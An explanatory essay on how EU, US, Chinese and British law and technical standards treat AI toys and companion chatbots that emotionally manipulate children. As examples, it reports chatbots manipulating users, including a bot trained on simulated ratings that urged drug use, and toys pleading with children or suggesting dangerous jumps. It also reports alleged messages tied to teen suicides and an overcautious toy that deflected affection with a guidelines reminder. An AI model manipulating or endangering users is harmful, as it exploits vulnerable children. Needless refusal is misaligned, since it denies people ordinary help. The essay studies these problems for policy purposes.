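European Union law bans emotional manipulation by AI only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and researchers have hardly begun to measure what harm a pleading toy does to a child. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain techniques, whoever the target is, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerable people, such as children. The maximum fine for breaking either rule is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

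The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets both bans. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) applies to an AI system on the EU market only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
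- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques.

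The Act doesn't define "subliminal". Most of the European Commission's examples would count as subliminal in psychology, such as images flashed too quickly to register and sounds hidden under other sounds. But the Commission's general description closely matches the broader definition that Bermúdez and colleagues favour, under which people may perceive a stimulus without realising how it influences them. Two of the examples, diverting people's attention and altering their sense of time, don't require a hidden stimulus.

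A purposefully manipulative technique is designed, or objectively aims, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's free choice. The ban applies even when people know about the attempt to influence them but can't resist it. One such technique is background audio that changes users' behaviour by making them more anxious.

A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong may not count as deceptive, particularly if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. Telling people they are talking to an AI reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that a chatbot labelled as AI could still break the ban.

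#### Whether anyone has to intend it

The European Commission interprets the rules as applying even if no human intended the manipulation or the harm. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they earn a high reward, as the chatbot did when Williams and colleagues trained it on simulated users' ratings. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A toy maker that had counted its toy's pleas and removed them would therefore have a much better defence than one that had never checked for them.

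This reading fits awkwardly with the Act's word "purposefully", and a court could decide that a habit nobody chose isn't purposeful. But the Act also covers techniques that only have the "effect" of distorting behaviour, which would be strange if every case required intent.

#### Distorted behaviour and significant harm

A distortion is "material" if it has a substantial impact on behaviour. The European Commission borrows the test from consumer law and asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, even if it hasn't done so yet. If the system tailors its influence to individuals, authorities can also consider its effect on a particular person.

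Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Brief, reversible effects count for less unless they happen often. Psychological harm may build up slowly. Harm that is tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

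Whether harm is "reasonably likely" depends partly on what the company could have foreseen and what it did about it. A company isn't responsible for a user's depression if other things in the user's life caused it and the company couldn't have known about them.

### The ban on exploiting a child's age

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority has to show that the system exploited the vulnerability, that this materially distorted behaviour or was meant to, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. It doesn't have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also doesn't have to show that the system impaired the ability to make an informed decision, because children are already less able to make one.

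The protection covers everyone under 18, as well as older people. Loneliness alone doesn't qualify someone for it, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely 40-year-old with an AI companion would usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

Three of the European Commission's examples are relevant to toys and companions:

- An AI toy offers digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.
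- A game studies each child's behaviour and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards so that the child plays compulsively. The possible harms include lost sleep, poor concentration and worse results at school.
- A system simulates human emotional responses in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment, manipulates how long children use it and distorts their idea of real relationships.

The third example describes much of what worries people about AI toys. The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach where harm to children is uncertain but could be serious, as with AI toys.

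### Toys A, B and C under both bans

| Question | Toy A: explains its sleepy face | Toy B: says it will be very sad | Toy C: voice tuned to prolong play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use a listed technique? | No | Yes, deceptive and probably manipulative | Yes, if "subliminal" has the wide meaning |
| Does it exploit the child's age? | No | Probably | Only if the voice works because she is a child |
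| Does it materially distort behaviour? | No | Plausibly | Depends on how much longer children play |
| Is significant harm reasonably likely? | No | Not from one late night, perhaps from many | Not from one late night, perhaps from many |

Toy B's statement is misleading, and a child may stay up because of it. Her hearing it clearly is no defence. No experiment has shown that a toy's plea makes children play longer, but an authority need only show that the plea is capable of this. It could cite the adults who left a robot on when it begged, and those who kept writing to a companion app after a clingy goodbye.

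The harm condition is harder to meet. One late night is a brief and reversible harm. But if the plea keeps a child up half an hour late on five nights a week, she loses 130 hours of sleep in a year, and the Commission lists lost sleep among the harms from the addictive game. An authority would still need evidence that the plea caused the loss, rather than something else such as a relaxed bedtime. Under Article 5(1)(b), it would not have to prove anything about techniques, but it would still have to show harm.

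Toy C could escape the ban before an authority considers whether it causes harm. Anyone with access to the maker's records could see that it tuned the voice to prolong play, and how well the voice works. If children play for two minutes longer, an authority might consider the effect too minor to be a material distortion of their behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) may not apply either if the voice keeps adults talking just as long, because it then wouldn't be exploiting a vulnerability due to age.

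The version of Toy C that helps children fall asleep is almost certainly legal under both bans. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, and conclude that it isn't likely to cause significant harm.

### Is the harm threshold too high?

Critics think the bans are too weak for artificial companions. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, calls the AI Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". The 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* welcomes the guidelines' attention to chatbots that imitate people, but warns that significant gaps remain.

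Toy B illustrates the problem. Most emotional pressure is slight on any one occasion, and its effects are spread over months. A family can't easily show that a toy made a child anxious or dependent, and an authority that waits for good evidence will act only after many children have owned the toy.

The guidelines also make it hard for a company to know in advance whether its companion is prohibited. The European Commission's second example is also a humanlike companion designed to keep users more engaged, but it is not prohibited because serious harm and unhealthy dependency aren't reasonably likely. It could have much the same features as the companion that makes its users dependent. The two differ largely in their effects on users, which a company may not learn until long after launch.

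The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would also ban ordinary persuasion and play. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, and it stresses that advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

This reply is only partly convincing. Even without the harm condition, ordinary persuasion would fall outside Article 5(1)(a), because it doesn't involve a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Play is a better argument for keeping the condition. Some games give a child a false impression and change what she does, as when a toy dragon whimpers until she "rescues" it or a toy pretends to be asleep so that she will whisper. Without the harm condition, the makers of these games could face fines of up to 7% of their turnover, depending on what an authority considered deceptive.

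A high threshold therefore makes sense for a penalty this severe, but it leaves Toy B's ordinary bedtime plea to other laws.

### Disclosure and emotion recognition

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes duties that don't depend on harm. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A business that uses AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, must inform them. This duty would not cover a toy that infers a child's sadness from her words alone.

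Both duties apply from 2 August 2026. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left them in place. The Omnibus also kept the manipulation bans but postponed other parts of the AI Act. For example, the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, which can include toys, now start on 2 August 2028.

The only delay in Article 50 is for machine-readable marks on AI-generated sound, images, video and text. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that this extension doesn't apply to systems that interact directly with people. The mark on a toy's synthetic voice is meant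 for software, so a child learns nothing from it.

Toy B could satisfy the first duty by saying, "I'm an AI, and I'll be very sad if you go." Article 50 requires the toy to disclose that this expression of sadness comes from an AI, but not what causes it or what purpose it serves.

### Advertising, toy safety and unfair practices

The EU's ban on subliminal advertising is older than the AI Act and applies whether or not the advertising causes harm. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2010 prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications on television and video services. It would cover a brand name flashed during a cartoon, but not what a toy says to a child at bedtime.

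The new Toy Safety Regulation will require makers of digitally connected toys to consider risks to children's mental health in their safety assessments, according to MediaLaws' *Talking Toys*. But the regulation adds no rules on AI and refers to the AI Act instead. It covers physical toys for children under 14, so companion apps are excluded. It doesn't apply until 1 August 2030.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is more useful now. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take a "transactional decision" they otherwise wouldn't, and it doesn't require significant harm. If a practice is aimed at children, authorities judge it by its effect on an average child. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, transactional decisions include continuing to use an online service, not just buying something. An authority could therefore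 argue that Toy B's plea is unfair because it misleads a child into playing on. The argument would be stronger if the extra play used up her free hours and her parents then had to pay for more.

### Enforcement so far

European authorities have used privacy laws to act against AI companions and talking toys. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the company had no proper legal basis for using the data and no effective age checks. Germany's network regulator banned a talking doll called Cayla in 2017 because it could serve as a hidden listening device. Neither authority had to prove manipulation, which is much harder to establish than a missing age check or a concealed microphone.

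Regulators have also begun to challenge designs that prolong use. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations broke the Digital Services Act. The case is a precedent for treating engagement features as a safety problem, but it does not automatically extend to toys, because the law's duties to protect minors apply to online platforms.

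### Two proposals from autumn 2026

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The Commission has since proposed two laws that could fill much of the gap. Both still need the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, before they can take effect.

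#### The KIDS Act

The European Commission published the first proposal, its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would require AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

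This would be easier to prove than a breach of Article 5, because an authority would have to show that dependency was likely, not that significant harm was. But the proposal doesn't settle when fondness becomes dependency. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, treats a bot that gets upset when a child leaves as a grey area, so even Toy B isn't a clear case. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce this behaviour. Companies would have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. Some AI toy makers are small companies, so the exemption could apply to them.

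The proposal would also, by default, stop these systems from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except for safety. For example, a companion could use a child's earlier mention of suicide but not what she said about her hamster. It would have to identify which remarks are relevant to safety, and a child's first hints of distress may not sound like a warning.

#### The Digital Fairness Act

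The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace the unfair-practices directive. Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would not require significant harm. The ban would cover a companion app's screen, but it is less clear whether a screenless plush toy's voice is an "online interface". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also identifies unanswered questions about the proposal's scope.

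A blacklist would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. If evidence showed that farewell appeals keep people from leaving, the Commission could try to add them. It could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that extend across the EU.

Another article would switch off paid virtual currencies for minors unless a parent approved them. This might affect the coins and gems that Common Sense Media found in AI toys, if children can buy them with real money.

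In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new prohibitions but objects that the proposal still leaves too much for users to do. That objection is especially strong for AI toys, since a four-year-old can't change a setting or file a complaint. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, so even if the Parliament and the Council agreed quickly, families would be unlikely to benefit before 2028.

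## Laws that ban particular chatbot features and AI toys

New York has a new law that lists things a chatbot may not do with a child. From 1 January 2027, to stop a toy from pleading with a child at bedtime, the state's attorney general will mostly need to show what the toy said, while a European authority has to show that significant harm is at least reasonably likely. New York and California have also passed temporary bans on selling AI toys. Under all of these state laws, a company can be liable even if nobody was manipulated.

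A list of banned features is easier to enforce than a general ban on manipulation, because an investigator can talk to a toy and record its answers. But lawmakers have to decide in advance which features are dangerous, so the list can forbid harmless remarks and omit harmful designs they didn't foresee.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). The law covers any generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including general assistants such as ChatGPT, AI companions and AI toys. Chatbots for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so a homework helper that also chats about football is covered.

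A company may offer the listed features only to users who have passed an age check, so if it doesn't check ages, it must switch the features off for adults too. It may take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are older. It must offer more than one kind of check, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and must normally delete the information collected for the check straight afterwards. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes how little time companies were given to comply, which was about nine weeks.

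The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to give up its profits, or to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each plea by a toy counts separately, its maker could owe up to $25 million for a thousand pleas.

Six of the twelve features concern the feelings and relationships that a chatbot expresses or invites. The examples are invented.

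| What a chatbot may not do with a minor | A remark this could rule out |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character | "I'm Pip the bear, and I'm so happy!" |
| State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | "I'm your friend" or "I'm your teacher" |
| Offer "personal opinions or emotional appeals", even if asked | "Please don't go" |
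| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "You're the cleverest girl I know" |
| Raise the user's emotions, beyond responding directly to what the user said | "Are you lonely tonight?" |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | "How is your hamster?" |

The other six are:

- deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings
- any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation
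- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encouraging a child to keep secrets, withdraw from people or avoid getting help
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- sexually explicit material.

The first feature includes fictional characters, so a maker can't defend a toy by comparing it to a talking bear in a film. A toy that plays a friendly dragon could break the law even if the child knows it is a game. The ban on emotional appeals applies to "prompted" outputs, so it would cover Miko 3's answer that it would feel very sad, even though the tester had asked how it would feel.

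The test for deception is also strict. An output counts as deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", whereas the standard in EU consumer law is the average child. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the company intended the deception or that any child believed it.

New York's limit on memory has no exception for safety, whereas the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would let a companion use a child's earlier mention of suicide. If a teenager in New York tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, the company can't let it take this into account on Tuesday without risking a violation. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the attorney general could perhaps soften the limit through regulations or an enforcement policy.

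#### The three toys under the list

Toy B clearly breaks the law. "I'll be very sad if you go" suggests a human emotion, makes an emotional appeal, and could deceive a credulous child about what the toy is.

Toy A might break it too. A sleepy face arguably suggests that the toy is alive, and the ban on the first feature has no exception for a toy that explains itself when asked. An attorney general is unlikely to sue over a sleepy face, but a cautious maker might replace the face with a picture of a moon.

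Toy C probably doesn't break this law. The toy says an ordinary goodnight, and the list of features doesn't cover tone of voice. The feature on engagement applies only when engagement overrides a safety guardrail, and a pleasant voice doesn't do that. The attorney general could try to add covert voice tuning by regulation, but would have to argue that the tuning simulates companionship or deceives minors. The law also doesn't require companies to keep records of how they chose a voice, so an investigator might never learn about the tuning.

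### California's reminders and audits

California began with a weaker law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) sets out SB 243's requirements. If a reasonable person might mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. Every operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

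Toy B could comply with SB 243 and keep pleading. A child who plays for an hour each evening would never hear the three-hour reminder, and it is doubtful whether such reminders reduce attachment. ArcaMax reports that Common Sense Media withdrew its support for the bill over "industry-friendly exemptions", while the technology group TechNet opposed it.

In the same month, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. In his veto message, Newsom objected that restrictions this broad might amount to a total ban on minors using such tools. His objection has some merit, because a language model can produce almost any sentence and a company can't easily prove that it will never produce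 a particular one. New York's law avoids part of this problem by naming features, although a company's compliance also depends on what its chatbot generates.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). This law has a better chance of exposing Toy C than New York's list of banned features, because an auditor could ask how the maker chose the toy's voice. The audit would work only if the auditor treated longer play as a risk and got access to the test results.

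According to the Canadian Toy Association, Washington State's HB 2225 restricts "manipulative engagement tactics", such as fostering emotional attachment and encouraging isolation from family.

### Temporary bans on AI toys

California's SB 867 bans a whole product instead of particular features. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot. It defines a toy as any physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Earlier versions said under 18. According to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, and Newsom approved it on 10 September 2026. The ban runs from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031.

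New York's ban covers chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. Governor Hochul signed it on 24 November 2026, and it runs for five years from 22 February 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, even without proof that a toy injured anyone.

Supporters of the bans relied heavily on tests of toys already on sale. *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2026) describes a tester who told Miko that they liked jumping from their bunk and asked where else they could jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added, "Just remember, be safe." The list of unsafe features probably wouldn't cover this reply, since a child who jumps for fun isn't harming herself on purpose. A product ban would apply even if lawmakers hadn't anticipated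 such a reply. Children Now (2026), the group that sponsored California's bill, adds that one flaw could affect millions of children at once, and that updates can change a toy after a family has bought it.

Some of the other evidence was weaker than lawmakers suggested. The California committee's analysis illustrates how chatbots can reinforce users' habits by quoting one that urged a user called Pedro to take methamphetamine. It omits that Pedro was simulated and that Williams and colleagues had trained the chatbot on simulated users' ratings.

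#### Which toys the bans cover

Toys A, B and C would probably all be illegal to sell in California. The state defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. All three toys use the same language model, so Toy A's honesty about its sleepy face wouldn't exempt it.

New York's ban is much narrower than it looks, because it applies only to toys that contain an "AI companion". The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines this as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify, but the October law already forbids unprompted questions about a child's emotions.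 Under a literal reading, a toy that obeys the October law is not an AI companion, and a company could keep selling it during the moratorium. A court might reject this reading because it would leave the ban with little effect, but a company facing a penalty of $15,000 a day would argue for it.

Neither law prohibits families from keeping a toy they own. A toy from Christmas 2026 can keep talking for years, and its maker can change its behaviour with an update. New York's list of unsafe features would still apply to what the toy says, but California's ban covers only making and selling toys, so families there have to rely on SB 243 and the audit law.

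Both bans are supposed to give experts and lawmakers time. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's bill, said the pause would let experts study how the toys affect children. The Senate's first version of the bill had a section on an interagency study, but the final text leaves it out, and California's law doesn't order any research either. Unless someone funds studies, lawmakers may know little more in 2031 than they do now.

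The Toy Association opposes moratoriums, favours studying the toys and is developing its own safety guidelines, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Studying the toys without a moratorium would keep useful ones on sale, but children would keep using untested ones in the meantime. A temporary ban is a reasonable precaution for children under about six, who understand these toys least and would lose few demonstrated benefits. The case is weaker for a 15-year-old, who in California can't buy a talking robot but can still use a chatbot on a phone.

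### What the lawsuits have established

Three cases involving teenagers featured in California's debate. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI character. His mother's lawsuit alleges that the company was responsible for his death. The committee's analysis quotes messages in which the character told him not to hurt himself, but also that it would die if it lost him. In a Texas case, parents allege that a chatbot encouraged their autistic 17-year-old son to harm himself and expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in 2025, allege that ChatGPT gave him advice on suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies causing his death.

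These are allegations, although the families have chat logs to support some of them. The logs can prove that a chatbot sent a message, but it is much harder to determine whether the message contributed to a death, because a teenager in such distress usually has other troubles too.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway issued the most important ruling in Setzer's case, allowing most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it would justify a claim, so she did not find that the chatbot caused his death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had also been sued, agreed to settle with several families, including Setzer's. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding who was at fault, and companies may settle for reasons such as cost and publicity.

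Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, Levy reports. The legislators who passed the new laws often wrote as if courts had already decided the cases. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, said companion chatbots "have already proven to be unsafe". The cases are good reasons to investigate and take precautions, but they don't yet prove that companion chatbots are unsafe.

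### Rules in China and calls in Britain

China has more directly targeted AI that discourages users from leaving. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. The rules would require companies to provide an easy way to exit and forbid them from obstructing users who want to leave. This would protect adults as well as children, and could apply to Toy B's plea regardless of its wording. The draft would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship.

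Another provision barred companies from designing products to addict users or replace human contact. Toy C's maker might break such a rule, since it tuned the toy's voice to prolong play.

British parliamentarians have called for AI toys to be withdrawn. This can pressure shops and ministers, but it has no legal force.

### Objections to the bans

American courts may decide that parts of these laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that the state hadn't shown that they cause harm. A company could make a similar argument about AI toys, since no experiment has shown that a toy's plea keeps children playing, let alone that it harms them.

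The states could reply that a chatbot's output may not be speech in the constitutional sense. Judge Conway said in 2025 that she wasn't prepared to hold that it was, but she was only one trial judge, speaking at an early stage of the case. The better reply is that governments may forbid companies to mislead their customers. A toy that tells a four-year-old that it will be sad makes a misleading claim about a product. This justifies banning Toy B's plea, but not banning a toy from saying that blue is a nice colour. If a court strikes out the ban on opinions, the rest of New York's list can remain in force, because the law makes each part independent of the others.

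The wording is also a problem. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "Well done, you counted to twenty!" is praise, and "You're a genius" after the same feat is probably flattery, but a company has to program its filter to handle everything in between. The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify the terms. Until then, a cautious company may block too much, and more children may get replies like the one from the toy Gabbo, which answered "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines.

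Levy reports that Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, considers the New York law stronger than any other state's law on AI and children. According to the New York State Senate, his organisation helped develop the law.

Critics also fear losing useful tools. Under New York's list, a chatbot suggesting a recipe couldn't take into account a nut allergy that a teenager mentioned last week. It also couldn't ask a child who had gone quiet whether she was upset. The toy bans have no exception for hospitals or therapy, so they could cover a language-model version of the robotic bear that cheered up young patients, if its maker designed it for play. Supporters can answer that adults keep all these features once they pass an age check, and that a child who has gone quiet needs a person. The second answer is persuasive when someone is nearby. For a teenager who has told only a chatbot that she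 is in trouble, New York would do better to let the chatbot ask whether she is upset and remember what she has said, while still banning it from begging her to stay.

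## Design standards and how to test a product against them

From January 2027, New York will ban toys from making emotional appeals to children, but the law includes no method for companies to check that their toys make none. Technical standards often supply this kind of detail. They are documents in which a recognised body sets out an agreed way to design, describe or test something. The British Standards Institution (BSI) and IEEE, an international organisation of engineers, both publish them.

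Companies can ignore a standard unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. American law, for example, requires toy makers to follow the ASTM F963 standard. Under many EU product laws, authorities presume that a product complies if it meets a standard that the European Commission has listed for that law. A voluntary standard can also be evidence in court of what a careful company would have done. But McStay (2026), who chaired the group that wrote a standard on AI companions, concedes in *Intimate Functionality* that a standard "counts for little until regulators give it teeth".

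The wording of a standard also affects how strict it is. Requirements use "shall", so a product or company can fail to meet them. Guides and recommended practices mostly use "should", so a company can follow half of the advice and still advertise that it consulted the document.

### The British rule on apparent emotions

In September 2010, two British research councils, the EPSRC and the AHRC, brought together roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists to write rules for robotics. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the five rules, usually called the EPSRC principles. They apply to the people who design, sell and use robots, because a robot can't be responsible for anything.

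The plain version of the fourth rule is that "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users". The more legal version forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and adds that a robot's machine nature should be transparent.

The group worried that a manufacturer could exploit people's attachment to a robot toy by claiming that the toy has needs or desires that cost the family more money. The group did not object to a robot that gives the impression of intelligence, as long as its owner can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is and "perhaps" what it was made to do. Of the four things a person may know about an expression, this condition guarantees only the source and, tentatively, the purpose.

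Toy B breaks the rule because it uses an illusion of sadness to keep a small child playing. Toy C may not break it, because its tuned voice needn't create an illusion of feeling. Boden and colleagues found this rule the hardest to phrase, and left open whether owners should be able to look up a robot's functions in a public register. They also said the principles weren't "hard-and-fast laws". The principles have had more practical influence through BS 8611, a British standard that incorporates them.

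### Looking for ethical hazards

BS 8611 is a guide to finding and reducing the ethical hazards of robots. The current edition covers psychological and social hazards over a robot's whole life (BSI, 2023). The 2016 edition listed 20 hazards, including deception and addiction, and suggested remedies and ways to verify them.

Winfield and Winkle (2020) show in *RoboTed* how a designer might use the guide. They imagine an internet-connected teddy bear that recognises its owner, tells stories and lets parents listen in remotely. For each hazard, they judge how likely the harm is and decide what to change.

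They rate the risk that a child will believe the bear has feelings for her as medium. They propose a chatbot that never says things like "I like you" or "why are you sad?", which would also rule out Toy B's plea. They give the same rating to the risk that she will play obsessively and neglect her family, and suggest a function in which the bear "needs to sleep now". The second remedy conflicts with the first because it gives the bear an invented inner state. The bear could end the game equally well by saying "I'm switching off now".

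The listening function lets parents use the bear as a child minder. Winfield and Winkle think the risk that parents will rely on it too much is so serious that the designer should remove the function. An assessment like this can therefore lead to changes in a product's design as well as added warnings.

Its weakness is that the ratings depend on judgement. Winfield and Winkle admit that there are no agreed measures for some psychological hazards, such as trusting a robot too much, and they advise designers to consult psychologists and a wide range of users. Two honest teams could still disagree about whether Toy B's plea is a medium or a high risk, and neither would have to measure how long the plea keeps children playing.

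### Standards on emulated empathy

IEEE has two documents on machines that appear to empathise. It published the first, IEEE 7014, in June 2024. According to IEEE, the document covers systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions, and aims to protect users from "bias, abuse or exploitation". Bakir and McStay (2024) explain in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* that it deals mainly with biometric systems, such as software that labels facial expressions.

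The second is closer to the toys and companions that worry parents. IEEE 7014.1, *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), covers general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or partners, and IEEE's board approved it in February 2026. It distinguishes weak empathy, which means detecting and responding to a person's emotional state, from strong empathy, which also involves fellow feeling and a sense of responsibility. Today's systems have only the weak kind, and the main harm the document identifies is that users mistake it for the strong kind.

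Some teenagers seem to make this mistake. In McStay and Vian Bakir's 2025 survey of 1,009 British 13- to 18-year-olds who used AI companions, 77% knew that AI can't feel, but 56% believed that AI companions can genuinely think.

The document makes 29 recommendations, with remedies that include:

- explaining weak empathy when someone first uses the product, and again during long sessions
- marking replies on the screen as simulated support
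- watching for early signs of dependency
- directing distressed users to human help.

The second remedy is unusual because it labels each individual expression, not just the product. Such labels would suit an app better than a plush toy with no screen. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises other recommendations as designing for well-being instead of "time-on-app" and backing claims with evidence. Both would apply to Toy C as well as Toy B, but a recommended practice can't compel a company to publish its evidence.

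Bakir and McStay argue that some deception about empathy is acceptable if it doesn't betray the user's trust or interests. On their view, a companion could speak warmly without feeling anything, but it couldn't use that warmth to keep a tired child awake. Their paper carries a notice that it is not an IEEE standard.

### Standards on nudging

A nudge steers people's choices without taking any option away. In June 2017, IEEE approved project P7008 to write a standard for nudging by robots and AI. More than nine years later, the standard is still a draft.

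P7008 is the clearest of these documents on the difference between open and unnoticed influence. An earlier description of it, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. By this definition, Toy B's plea is an overt nudge and Toy C's voice is a hidden one. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted* adds that such systems may choose whom to nudge and learn which nudges work. Training for engagement could produce either toy in this way.

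The newer description, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, refers only to influence "by subtle means". Its evidence requirement is stricter. An organisation would have to produce specific documents showing that it took adequate steps to prevent harm. If the final text keeps this requirement, the maker of Toy C would have to address the toy's voice in those documents.

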